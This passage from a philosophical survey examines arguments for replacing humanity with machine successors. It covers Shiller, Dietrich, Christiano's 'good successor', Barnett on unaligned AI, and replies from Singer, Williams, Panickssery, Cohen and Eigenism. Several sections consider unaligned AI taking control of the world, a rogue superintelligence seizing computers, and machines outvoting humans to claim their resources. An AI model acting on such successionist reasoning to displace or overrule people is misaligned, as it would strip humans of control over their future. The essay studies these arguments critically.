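The shared world's total welfare is less than 1 per cent below M's, and its average is 79.98 instead of 80. Going from H to the shared world achieves 99 per cent of the gain from replacing humanity. Under the Future Beneficence Principle, people should act when they can *greatly* improve the well-being of future generations, so the principle supports creating the machines far more strongly than it supports ending humanity.

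A strict follower of the total view would still want the missing 74 billion units of welfare. Each human in the shared world uses enough resources to support ten machines, so keeping her means giving up 800 units of machine welfare for 60 units of her own. But anyone who gives even modest weight to human survival, diversity or the wishes of people now alive could think the loss justified.

The shared world would still involve an enormous decline, since one hundred million people is roughly the population of Vietnam. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describe a more generous arrangement in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital minds that gain far more welfare from them, and giving humans 0.01 per cent and the digital minds the rest. On the total view, leaving humans 0.01 per cent is about 99.99 per cent as good as leaving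 them nothing. It might also be more than 90 per cent as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds could create astronomical wealth. If the economy grew 10,000-fold, 0.01 per cent of it would equal everything people have today.

Bostrom has proposed the same sort of bargain on a larger scale. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) recounts that he considered the possibility that morality requires turning all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure, which would kill us. He suggested sparing a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, since a hundred billion other galaxies could still be used to produce pleasure.

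Shiller's concession that a token human population could remain therefore removes extinction from the Artificial Replacement Thesis, which becomes the claim that most resources should go to whichever beings can live best. That claim is still radical, since acting on it would displace humanity, but people could accept it without wanting *Homo sapiens* to end.

Humans might still be unable to keep their share. In the shared world, machines would outnumber them 990 to 1 and would win every vote. Once the machines existed, everyone should, by a simple utilitarian calculation, hand over the last 1 per cent too. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that people have reason not to create such beings, because the beings would have the stronger claim to scarce resources.

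Shulman and Bostrom suggest making most of the new minds want to uphold the arrangement. They ask whether engineering this consent would be wrong, as many people think it would be wrong to engineer a child's genes to make her obedient. They reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, and could choose ones that cause it no inner conflict. This is a reasonable defence, though it relies on the same fine control over minds that Shiller assumes.

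Shiller says that readers who find his conclusion absurd may treat the argument as a *reductio* and reject at least one of its assumptions. He sees three natural ways to do this. Readers could hold that people cannot create artificial minds, or could never know that they had; that humans have a value that nothing else can easily replace; or that people owe future generations very little, a view he calls extreme.

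*Eigenism* (2026) considers how new lives would relate to existing ones, and gives most moral weight to individuals, human or artificial, who bring something irreplaceable to their community. A vast number of interchangeable contented machines would then add little. However, a hermit whom nobody would miss can suffer as much as anyone else, and it is hard to believe that his suffering matters less. Another reply to Shiller, that humans and better beings could share the world, avoids this problem because it accepts his assumptions and rejects only the step from creating better beings to ending humanity.

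### Dietrich's argument from human wrongdoing

The philosopher Eric Dietrich, in *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), reaches much the same conclusion as Shiller, but mainly because of how badly humans behave rather than how badly their lives go. He says people are causing a mass extinction of other species ("humans are asteroids") and commit terrible crimes against one another, many of which he blames on evolution. For instance, he connects the higher risk of abuse for children who live with a stepfather to the behavior of some monkeys, among which a male that takes over a group kills the infants his predecessor fathered. He explains rape in a similar way, based on a theory that many scientists reject.

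Dietrich doubts that education could overcome such tendencies. He proposes working out the algorithms that govern the human mind, removing at least some of the parts responsible for abominable behaviour, and building machines that preserve art, science and our better qualities. He thinks humans should then "exit, stage left".

The argument's weakest step is the inference that an evolved tendency must be permanent. Murder rates in western Europe have fallen more than tenfold since the late Middle Ages, far too quickly for genetic change to explain. *Homo Sapiens 2.0* (2011), a later version of the argument, accepts that people become more moral but denies that they can become moral enough for all life on Earth to flourish. Even if this is right, extinction is a strange remedy for crimes whose victims are mostly human. It would end child abuse only because there would be no children. Well-behaved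 machines could instead help protect children and wildlife without replacing humanity.

Dietrich responds at length to the objection that machines that inherited a finished scientific view of the world, without ever having believed in gods or thunderbolts, might feel no awe and so produce no art or profound science. He replies that philosophy would still puzzle them, because they would not know why consciousness exists or what makes an act right. These questions might well keep the machines interested, but his reply does not explain why humans would have to be gone before machines could think about them.

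### Successors as a last resort

Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça defend a much narrower proposal. They argue that if human extinction were imminent and irreversible, perhaps because of a pandemic or runaway climate change, it would be better to create silicon-based successors that preserve some of what is valuable in human beings than to do nothing. In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) objects that Torres linked even their paper to digital eugenics, although he and Lavazza do not want humanity to die out or machines to replace it. His objection is fair, because he and Lavazza compare successors with an empty planet, not with a living humanity as Shiller and Dietrich do.

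*AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on the proposal, calls it an insurance policy but suggests that the money might be better spent on preventing extinction. It adds that the plan may not work against a rogue superintelligence, which could stop people from creating the successors or take the computers they run on. A friendly AI strong enough to protect the successors would probably be strong enough to save humanity too. The commentary also questions whether successors without consciousness would be worth much.

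The insurance would be worth buying if it added more expected value than spending the same money on preventing extinction. Let V be the value of humanity's future, and suppose the chance of extinction is 10 per cent. If the money could reduce that chance to 9 per cent, prevention would be worth 0.01V. Suppose it could instead provide a 20 per cent chance that, if humans died out, successors would preserve half of V. That would also be worth 0.01V (0.10 × 0.20 × 0.5V). If extinction were certain, prevention would be worth nothing and the insurance would be worth 0.1V. But by then it might be too late to build the successors, so people would have to buy the insurance while prevention could still work.

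## Which machine successors would have value

Lavazza and Vilaça's insurance policy and Shiller's much bolder plan both depend on the successors being worth having. Writers on the subject use five main tests of whether successors would have value, often without distinguishing between them.

- Consciousness: the successor has experiences, so there is something it is like to be it.
- Capacity for welfare: its life can go well or badly for it.
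- Worthwhile aims: it pursues things worth pursuing, such as knowledge or the relief of suffering.
- Moral conduct: it treats other beings well, including any humans who remain.
- Continuity with human culture: it carries on knowledge, projects and values that people began.

### Four hard cases

Imagine four successors. The Scientist is a network of programs that makes one great discovery after another and experiences nothing. The Idler feels intense bliss and never does anything. The Clipmaker is conscious, wants only to make paperclips, and enjoys making each one. The Copy is a working replica of a human mind, running on a computer.

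| Successor | Conscious | Welfare | Worthwhile aims | Moral conduct | Continuity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientist | no | none, on most views | yes | possible | possible |
| Idler | yes | very high | no | harmless | no |
| Clipmaker | yes | high | no | depends on where it gets its steel | little |
| Copy | uncertain | like the original's, if conscious | like the original's | like the original's | strong |

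Erler, whose commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?* questioned the insurance policy, imagines a world much like the Scientist's. Systems resembling AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, keep advancing science and culture, but no conscious being notices. Erler doubts that such a world has much value. Few people would want extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, even if they acquired encyclopaedic knowledge or finished a novel that nobody would consciously read.

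Erler grants that an unconscious successor could have a good life if knowledge and satisfied desires count as welfare even without feeling. It might even be one of us, if a person survives as long as enough of her memories, beliefs and desires continue. But he finds these assumptions unpersuasive, and thinks the reasons for creating successors would be much stronger if they were conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça replied that their successors would still be worth creating.

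The Scientist's discoveries would be very valuable if conscious beings could use them. A cure for malaria, for example, matters because people get malaria. If there were nobody to cure, only a perfectionist, who values knowledge and achievement for their own sake, would see much value in the discovery.

The Idler has what the Scientist lacks, and a hedonist would be content with a universe full of Idlers. Many people would not, for the same reason they would refuse to spend their lives in the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary "experience machine", which supplies whatever experiences its user likes. The Idler is still a moral patient, and torturing it would be wrong, but a being can deserve protection without being an adequate heir to humanity.

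The Clipmaker's goal is trivial, but so is a stamp collector's, and a contented stamp collector's life still has some value. The Clipmaker becomes alarming when it has power. A collector who always wanted more and controlled the world's steel would take the steel from bridges and hospitals. The more power a successor has, the more its aims and conduct matter compared with how it feels.

Philosophers dispute whether the Copy would be the same person as the original. If a company makes two copies of Ana, both will remember her childhood, but they cannot both be her, because they are two people. Those who think a person is a living animal would say that neither copy is Ana. The answer matters a great deal to Ana if she hopes to escape death, but it matters less to the Copy's value, since a happy and kind new person is worth as much as a happy and kind existing one. The Copy would also inherit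 any cruelty the original had.

Lavazza and Vilaça describe a looser kind of continuity. They consider uploading a person's mind too difficult, and would instead give an AI system extensive knowledge and behavioural dispositions typical of human beings. Such a system could carry on human culture without experiencing anything.

Of the five criteria, consciousness is the hardest to give up, but it isn't enough to make a successor valuable, because a mind in endless agony is also conscious. A successor that meets all five criteria at first may later stop meeting them, since competition could remove the traits its designers chose.

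### Faggella's worthy successor

Dan Faggella, who organised the New York symposium, uses the term "worthy successor" for a machine that ought to take over from humanity. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports his view that creating one should be the purpose of developing AI. The Trajectory's *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games* is the last of six podcast interviews on the theme. His notes to it describe the series as a search for "posthuman intelligences that deserve to steer the future beyond humanity".

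Deserving to steer requires more than having a valuable life. A baby's life has enormous value, but nobody would let a baby run a government. By this standard the Idler does not qualify, however happy it is, and a successor's aims and conduct matter at least as much as its experiences.

The invitation-only symposium took place at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Sigal Samuel's report in Vox opens with a dissenter, former congressman Brad Carson, who told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool that lets humans flourish, and that this was possible. Faggella called him brave and said Carson was in probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

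Carson can accept that a worthy successor is possible and still see no need to build one. But his alternative, using machines purely as tools, is easiest to defend if they are unconscious. If they had feelings and interests, using them this way would look like slavery, so Carson too has a reason to care which machines are conscious.

A commenter on *Alignment and succession* imagines an engineered forest with climbable trees, glowing mushrooms, no biting insects, and bears that never attack people. He would love such a forest to exist, but he wouldn't want it to replace all the others. Similarly, even if a machine passed every test of value, there might be no reason to replace humanity with it.

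### Danaher's artificial offspring

Most successionists stress the value that machines' lives would have for the machines themselves, but Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that creating them would make our own lives more meaningful.

1. The lives of those who come after us are an important source of meaning in our lives now.
2. People have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to sustain what gives their lives meaning.
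3. So they have reason to make it more likely that such later lives will exist.
4. Artificial offspring are more likely to provide them than biological children are.
5. So people have reason to create artificial offspring.

The first premise comes from Samuel Scheffler, who predicts that people would despair if they knew humanity was about to go extinct. He supports this prediction with two thought experiments. In one, a person learns that everyone else will die in a disaster 30 days after her own peaceful death, and much of what she does, such as searching for a cure for cancer, seems pointless. In the other, everyone becomes infertile. Nobody dies early, so despair here would suggest that people care about later generations and not only about their own families.

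Danaher infers that people care whether their successors have similar interests and values and continue science, art and the relief of suffering, not whether they share genes. He argues that robots could be such successors and would be hardier than humans. They would need no oxygen, could survive long journeys between stars, and might escape disease and much of the pain of dying. He also insists that they should not be drastically more intelligent than humans, because they might then stop caring about human projects.

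This makes continuity with human culture the central test. The argument gives only limited support for succession, since Danaher says people could have biological and artificial offspring side by side. His fourth premise also compares robots with unenhanced human children. He answers that heavily enhanced children would amount to artificial offspring anyway, but that is a broad use of "artificial", and it allows the successors to include many enhanced humans.

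Danaher thinks people should judge whether robots are conscious by how they behave, as parents do with their children, since nobody can observe another person's experiences. But parents also know that their children have brains like theirs, which developed in the same way. Danaher himself suggests building robots with a warning system that detects injury without any raw feeling of pain. Such a robot would pull its hand out of a fire much as a child does, so an observer who went by behaviour alone would wrongly conclude that it felt pain.

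### Christiano on unaligned AI

Danaher's offspring share human values by design. The AI researcher Paul Christiano asked in 2018 when an *unaligned* AI, one that isn't trying to do what people want, would be morally valuable. He calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction has no value, a future under a good successor must be at least 90 per cent as valuable as one with an aligned AI.

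Christiano separates two properties that people easily confuse: being a moral patient, and having preferences that it would be good to satisfy. He thinks the second matters more for the long-run future, because a powerful AI's preferences would determine what happens to all the other stars and galaxies. The Clipmaker is a moral patient, but it would not be good to satisfy its preferences.

Optimists tend to compare AI systems to children, who will surprise their parents but probably turn out well. Christiano thinks companies are an equally accurate comparison, and he imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of profit. He also worries about misplaced sympathy, because developers could make such a system better than humans at seeming human, and anyone who doubted its worth would then look like a moral monster.

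He still thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors. If decent aliens evolved on another planet, many people would be reluctant to wrong them merely because humans reached the stars first. He illustrates this with a plan he calls "completely insane".

1. People simulate a planet until a civilisation evolves there that is slightly less advanced than ours.
2. They show its inhabitants the real world and hand over control.
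3. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world and gain another, and all would avoid a 10 per cent risk of extinction.
4. A selfish civilisation could accept a world and give nothing in return. So before handing over control, the simulators test whether the inhabitants would do the same for others.

One critic objected that predicting how an alien society would behave might be as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano answered that people who could rerun evolution could do a great many experiments. But those experiments would raise a moral problem if the simulated people were conscious and most of them failed the test.

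Christiano does not recommend building an unaligned successor, even a promising one, because handing over control is final and an aligned AI would let people think longer before doing it. He treats good successors as a fallback in case alignment proves too difficult. When he forced himself to guess, he estimated that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover, on average, about 25 per cent of the value lost by failing to align it, though he added that more thought might move the figure to 0 or above 90. He requires 90 per cent of a good successor, so on his numbers it matters a lot which unaligned AI people get.

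### Barnett's case for equal value

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett is more hopeful about the ordinary unaligned AI that developers might build by accident. He argues that, on the total view, a future run by such systems might be about as good as one run by humans. He considers two obvious reasons to think it would be worse and finds both weak.

One objection is that unaligned AIs might be unconscious. Barnett replies that aligned and unaligned systems would have similar training, so probably either both would be conscious or neither would. He also doubts that consciousness is rare. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago, which suggests that consciousness evolved at least twice. On this view, if the Clipmaker enjoys its work, it doesn't matter that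 paperclips are trivial, just as the pleasure of owning a luxury watch still counts even though the watch is trivial.

The other is that humans might deliberately fill the universe with happy beings, while AIs would not. Barnett points out that few humans plan to do this. People create sentient animals mostly to eat them, and they would rather preserve a wilderness than cover it with computers running contented minds. AIs trained on human writing would pick up human moral concepts, and could be more utilitarian than people.

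Barnett claims that the total view alone gives no clear reason to prefer aligned AI. He still thinks the deaths of everyone alive would be a terrible loss, and he supports alignment for the sake of existing people.

Ryan, a commenter who works on preventing AI takeover, replied that most of the value in the future would come from whoever sets out to create it. Suppose resources devoted to making good lives produce 1,000 times as much value as resources spent on ordinary consumption. If a share a of resources goes to this purpose, total value is proportional to

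(1 − a) + 1,000a

If a, the share of resources given to the project, is 1 per cent, the total value is 10.99, and 91 per cent of that comes from the project. If a is 0.1 per cent, the total is only 1.999. A human future would therefore be more than five times as good as an AI one if humans gave 1 per cent and AIs gave 0.1 per cent, even if both spent nearly everything on themselves.

Barnett asked why happiness that an AI creates for itself should count for less than happiness someone creates out of altruism. It shouldn't, but Ryan's point was about quantity, since selfish beings improve their own lives and have little reason to create trillions of others. He also expects current training methods to give AIs preferences about outcomes in the world rather than about their own experiences. Barnett also asked, more tellingly, why humans should be expected to give more than AIs. In reply, Ryan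 predicted, with little evidence, that thoughtful people who reflect for long enough will converge on values near his own and that AIs are less likely to do so.

Another commenter, Rohin, offered a toy model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, and humans hold 1,000 of them, including his. An aligned AI gives each of these equal weight, so his values get 1/1,000. An unaligned AI holds S sets chosen at random. The chance that his are among them is S/1,000,000, and if they are, they get a weight of 1/S. The expected weight is

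(S/1,000,000) × (1/S) = 1/1,000,000

His values therefore do 1,000 times better under aligned AI. The same holds for utilitarian values, provided some humans have them.

The model assumes that an unaligned AI's values are random, which Barnett denies. If the AI also held 1,000 sets of values and took half of them from humans, Rohin's set would get a share of about 1/2,000, and the advantage of alignment would shrink from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 2. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of human morality an AI would still have if alignment failed.

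Barnett also asked whether Rohin would say the same about the next human generation, whose values nobody knows either. Utilitarianism hardly existed as a movement 500 years ago, so it could disappear. Rohin accepted that a generation devoted to war and slavery would be bad, but he expected to have more values in common with future humans than with unaligned AIs.

### Evidence on machine consciousness

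Scientists have no generally accepted test for consciousness, so much of the evidence is expert opinion. *Futures with Digital Minds* surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The survey asked about computer systems with subjective experience and a capacity for welfare at least roughly as great as a typical human's.

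The median respondent put the chance that such systems are possible at 90 per cent, and the chance that someone will ever create one at 73 per cent. By date, the median estimates were:

| By the end of | Chance that a digital mind exists |
| --- | --- |
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

The survey's organisers warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. They point to a larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and others, also from 2025, in which AI researchers and the American public gave the same median date, 2050, for an even chance of AI with subjective experience. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because it may mean that the researchers' specialist knowledge adds little to their estimates.

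Some theories of consciousness give the forecasts some support. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once, and a computer could be built to do something similar. Other theories tie consciousness to living bodies or to the physical structure of the brain. If one of those is right, no program would be conscious, however well it performed. AI systems' reports of their feelings are hard to use as evidence, because language models learn from billions of sentences in which people describe theirs. Most respondents expected that many digital minds would claim to be conscious, and that a minority of unconscious systems would too.

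Even if successors were conscious, they might not be happy. The respondents leaned slightly towards expecting digital minds' welfare to be positive overall, but reached no consensus. Some thought designers would aim for well-being, and others expected neglect, mistreatment or suffering during training.

### How probable consciousness would have to be

In the earlier comparison, total welfare was 600 billion in the human world H and 8,000 billion in the machine world M. Suppose M has value only if its minds are conscious, and let p be the probability that they are. M then has the higher expected total when

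p × 8,000 > 600, or p > 0.075

So someone who accepts the total view and thinks there is at least an 8 per cent chance that the machines would be conscious should prefer M. The survey does not provide p, because it gives the chance that someone will create a digital mind somewhere, not the chance that a particular population of successors would consist of digital minds.

The threshold rises if the machines might be miserable. Let q be the probability that they have lives at 80, given that they are conscious, and suppose that otherwise they have lives at −80. Then M is better only when

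p × (2q − 1) > 0.075

If p is 50 per cent, q must be above 57.5 per cent. If q is one half, M is never better, even if the machines are certain to be conscious. The survey's slight lean towards positive welfare is too vague to show whether the successors would meet the threshold.

Many people would refuse to let such a calculation decide an irreversible choice. At p = 8 per cent, M's expected total is 640 billion against 600 billion for H, but there is a 92 per cent chance that replacing humanity would leave a universe in which nobody feels anything. Nor can anyone distinguish a probability of 7 per cent from one of 8 per cent here. And if M were 10,000 times larger, the threshold would fall to 0.00075 per cent, so the calculation could justify any sacrifice if the promised utopia were large enough.

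One response is to be cautious about risk, for example by ranking worlds by the square root of total welfare, so that extra welfare counts for less as the total grows. The threshold then becomes √0.075, or about 27 per cent. Defenders of expected value object that this makes a happy life count for less merely because many others exist, which conflicts with giving everyone's good equal weight. They add that keeping H is also a gamble, because if p is 50 per cent, it carries an even chance of giving up 7,400 billion units of welfare. They also say that promises of larger utopias are less likely to come true, but this answers the problem of enormous promises only if the probability falls at least as fast as the promised utopia grows.

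Even someone who maximises expected value can have reason to wait. Suppose p is 50 per cent and further research could settle whether the machines would be conscious. Choosing M today has an expected total of 4,000 billion. Doing the research first, then choosing M if they are conscious and H if they aren't, gives 0.5 × 8,000 + 0.5 × 600, or 4,300 billion. Waiting is better as long as the delay reduces M's value by less than 7.5 per cent.

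A reader put a similar argument to Barnett, but it did not persuade him. Waiting preserves a valuable option only if people would later choose well, and he thinks it arbitrary to assume that the choice should be based on human values. People alive today will also die of old age while they wait, when advanced AI might have extended their lives. That is a real loss to them, but it is a reason to develop better medicine quickly, not to give machines irreversible control. People could also create most of M immediately and keep a small human population to reverse the decision if the machines turned out to feel nothing. That would work only if the humans could take the resources back from machines that outnumbered them by hundreds to one.

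## Whether human preferences deserve special protection

Calculations like these count human preferences as one item among many. A person could accept all the figures, agree that world M would hold far more happiness than world H, and still object to world M for any of three reasons.

- Partiality: people may favour human beings because they are human themselves. Example: a mother feeds her own child first, without claiming that he is better than the neighbours' child.
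- Fragility: human preferences may be the only reliable route to anything valuable. Example: a cook who loses a recipe and guesses the ingredients may end up with something inedible.
- Legitimacy: people may have a right not to be overruled, even by someone who knows better. Example: a surgeon needs the patient's permission for an operation that would certainly help.

Partiality gives a judge at the universal standpoint no reason to side with humanity, but fragility and legitimacy might.

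### The quarrel between Larry Page and Elon Musk

*Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) describes the best-known argument about partiality to humans, which took place at one of Musk's birthday parties in Napa Valley. Musk warned that AI systems might make humanity irrelevant or extinct. Larry Page, then head of Google, asked why that would matter, and suggested that if a machine could be conscious, its consciousness would be just as valuable as a human's. He called Musk a "specist", and Musk answered that he was indeed pro-human.

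Isaacson dates the party to 2013. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, date it to July 2015, and their newspaper spoke to two of the guests. In their account, Page expected that humans would eventually merge with machines and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources until the best one won.

Musk gave his own account in April 2026, when he testified in his suit against OpenAI. He said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives", according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*. The story helped Musk's case, because he told the jury that he had founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. The jury rejected his suit in May, as Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*,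 but the case was about OpenAI's shift to a for-profit structure, so the verdict did not settle what Page had said at a party.

Page's own words are harder to find. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as calling digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, but the phrase comes from the physicist Max Tegmark's summary of Page's view in the book *Life 3.0*.

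According to Isaacson, Musk told Page that human consciousness is a precious flicker of light in the universe, and also that he likes humanity. Page could answer the first point by showing that machines would be conscious too, but no fact about machines could answer the second. Truthdig doubts that Musk is as partial to humans as he sounds, since his company Neuralink aims to connect human brains to computers, and suggests that he mainly cares about *what* replaces humans.

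### Singer's argument against speciesism

Page's insult comes from the debate about animals. The philosopher Peter Singer made the word "speciesism" famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). His *Why Speciesism is Wrong* restates the book's claim that speciesism is a bias similar in important respects to racism and sexism.

1. Any being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering.
2. Equal interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them.
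3. Someone's race or sex is no reason to count her interests for less.
4. Species is no better a reason, because pain is bad on account of how it feels, not on account of who feels it.

Newborn babies can't reason, and some animals reason better than they do. This is a problem for the common reply that humans matter more because they can reason. Anyone who thinks babies matter as much as adults must base that view on something other than the ability to reason.

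Singer's principle doesn't make every death equally bad, since a being with plans for the future may lose more by dying. It would forbid cruelty to conscious machines, but it doesn't show that replacing people with machines would be acceptable, because it also covers people's interest in staying alive. Suppose conscious machines controlled the planet and some humans proposed to wipe them out. Someone who would object to this as strongly as to machines wiping out humans is opposed to killing and isn't a speciesist. Page's charge of speciesism therefore applies only to any preference Musk still has for humans after counting everyone's interests equally.

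The philosopher Shelly Kagan, whom Singer is answering, suggests that many apparent speciesists really favour *persons*, beings who are aware of themselves and make plans. That view may explain why people put humans ahead of mice, but it would not be a reason to put humans ahead of machines, which might be persons too.

### Williams and the well-meaning aliens

Bernard Williams defends the preference that Singer attacks. In *The Human Prejudice* he argues that "she is a human being" can be a reason to help someone, just as "she is my daughter" can, without any further fact about her abilities. The course notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* mention his example of a person trapped in a burning building. People who hear that a human being is inside act without first asking how intelligent she is.

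Williams then imagines benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who know human history well. They conclude that humans are incurable and that this part of the universe will never improve until someone removes them, so they propose to do it for the greater good. Williams thinks the only question left at this point is "Which side are you on?", and he doesn't try to find a mistake in the aliens' reasoning.

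The aliens' good intentions matter to Williams's question. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a blog post about animal experiments, puts the question in a story where the aliens are malevolent, and almost anyone would side with humanity in that case. The post also argues that a truly moral civilisation would not experiment on moral agents. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar point about a fleet of advanced aliens who plan to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. He bets that even Page would fight them. He also thinks it would be strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out her people. He says that aliens who want to kill humanity are not as superior as they think.

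This is convincing about the fleet, but it doesn't answer Williams's question, because it depends on a fault in the aliens. In the harder case, the aliens are right about the greater good. An impartial utilitarian would then have to help them, which Williams expects most readers to find monstrous.

### Whether the same loyalty would excuse racism

Singer replied that people have asked "Which side are you on?" in wars and in racial and religious conflicts, often to silence anyone who doubted that their own side was right. The Nazis would have said that a German who hid a Jewish family in 1942 was on the wrong side. If loyalty to one's kind needs no justification, it is hard to see what was wrong with the Nazis' demand for loyalty.

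Williams rejected the comparison between favouring humans and racism. He thought that racists seldom treat skin colour as a reason in itself. When asked why it matters, they falsely claim that the other race is stupid or dangerous. He thought "She is a human being" could be a reason without any such further claim. But some racists openly say that they prefer their own kind, and their honesty doesn't make their conduct acceptable.

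In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams against both Singer and the philosopher Julian Savulescu. Savulescu objects that Williams ignores how arbitrary species membership is, and that he relies on internalism about reasons, a disputed theory that people have a reason to do something only if it connects with what they already care about. On that theory, the aliens' argument gives a person no reason to step aside unless it appeals to something she already cares about. This protects her less than it seems to, because many people already care about the happiness of all conscious beings, and the aliens could appeal to that.

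A better way to separate acceptable loyalty from racism is to look at what the loyalty permits. A father may spend his money on his own daughter's education while other children go without, but he may not take a stranger's kidney for her. Acceptable loyalty lets people give more to those close to them, as long as they respect the rights everyone has. Racist regimes have gone far beyond this limit by taking other people's land, labour and lives. Under the same rule, people could refuse to build machines that would replace them, or keep a share of the planet for their children, but they could not enslave conscious machines.

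The comparison with animals also obscures a problem with favoring humans. Unlike cows, machines that can talk could demand reasons from those who exclude them, as women and black people could. Answering "we prefer our own kind" would repeat what those groups were told for centuries.

### Panickssery's comparison with family

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery argued for partiality toward humans in a 2025 essay. Successionists often ask her why a definition of value should require human bodies. She concedes that such a definition would be hard to justify, but says she isn't relying on one. She prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She would not let anyone kill or sterilise her relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people, and she sees no reason to let anyone do the same to humanity.

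She doesn't object to change itself. Chimpanzee-like apes evolved into humans, and she could accept a similarly gradual improvement if each generation came from the last and endorsed it. She contrasts this with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, the llamas become intelligent and morally good, and they peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She also grants that if extinction were almost inevitable, building a worthy successor would be worth trying.

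One reader objected that biology has also given him an urge to hurt people who oppose him, which he works hard to suppress. So a preference being innate doesn't settle whether to act on it. Another reader replied that people should suppress an urge when it undermines their other goals, and that loving one's family usually doesn't. The first reader said that loving his family might undermine his, because he also wants as much joy and as many kinds of mind as possible. He added that people might one day love artificial children more than biological ones.

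Both sides can accept that last point. Panickssery's argument is based on what people care about now, so it doesn't apply to someone who already feels about machines the way she feels about her family. It also doesn't justify such a person sterilising Panickssery's family.

### Cohen on keeping what already exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued, in an essay published in 2011 after his death, that people have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when they could exchange them for something somewhat better. Unlike partiality, this kind of conservatism doesn't depend on who is doing the preferring.

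Suppose a museum owns a painting worth 100 on some scale of artistic value, and could destroy it to obtain a new one worth 105. A director who cares only about the collection's total value will make the trade. Cohen thinks that a person who values the painting will refuse, because she values that particular picture, not the amount of value it has. He also noticed that people become attached to things with little value of their own, such as an eraser he had used for decades.

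Humanity is a valuable thing that already exists, so Cohen's view counts against exchanging it for machines with slightly better lives. A fair-minded alien could share this reason, since it doesn't depend on being human. But it is a bias rather than an absolute rule. Cohen allowed that a large enough gain can justify a loss, and he did not want to conserve injustice. In the earlier comparison, M's total welfare was more than 13 times H's. A follower of Cohen would have to decide whether that is enough, because he did not specify in his essay how large a gain must be. The same reason would also protect conscious machines once they exist, and anyone who later wanted to switch them off and replace them with better ones would have to overcome it.

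### Eigenism and the weight of connection

*Eigenism*, a 2026 preprint by Dan Hendrycks, gives partiality a formula. Each agent values an outcome at

S = Σ c·w

where w is a being's well-being, c is how closely that being is connected to the agent, and the sum runs over every being that has well-being. An egoist sets c at 1 for himself and 0 for everyone else. A utilitarian sets it at 1 for everyone. Hendrycks thinks that both are wrong, and that c should fall gradually from oneself to family and friends and then to strangers, without reaching zero.

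On this view, a parent who saves her child from a fire instead of two strangers isn't biased. The child carries much of what makes the parent who she is, such as shared memories and values, so she saves part of herself by saving him. Hendrycks applies the same idea to public officials. He asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that turns electricity into intense bliss. A utilitarian might say yes, but Hendrycks says the mayor holds office on behalf of a particular community, and the supercomputer has no connection to that community.

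To measure c, Hendrycks treats a person or a community as a collection of pieces of information, such as memories, skills and customs. If n beings carry the same piece, each receives 1/n of the credit for it, so a trillion identical machines together get no more credit than one would get alone. He bases his objection to replacing humanity with interchangeable machines on this rule, which also lets him avoid the repugnant conclusion.

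The formula resists replacement less firmly than he suggests. Because carriers share the credit for each piece, the piece counts once, at the average well-being of those who carry it. Judge H and M from the point of view of today's human community. In H, humans with welfare of 60 carry everything, so S = 60. In M, suppose that machines with welfare of 80 carry a fraction q of the community's information and that the rest is lost. M then scores higher when

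80q > 60, or q > 0.75

Machines would fail this test if they knew nothing of humanity, but would pass if they had absorbed more than three quarters of its culture and memories, even if no human survived. Hendrycks rejects that outcome and calls living people the densest carriers of their own patterns. To rule it out, he would have to show that more than a quarter of what matters about people can never be transferred to a machine, or add a separate rule against replacing people.

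The worry about racism also applies to Eigenism. A man who has lived only among people of one ethnic group shares more memories and customs with them, so under the formula he should care more about them. Hendrycks can answer that strangers still count, and that a serious harm to them can outweigh a small benefit to friends. How much this protects strangers depends on how fast c falls.

### Whether value is fragile

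A person can support protecting human preferences without favouring humans, if she thinks that almost any other preferences would lead to a worthless future. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in "Value is Fragile" (2009) that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shaped it inherited human morals reliably and in detail.

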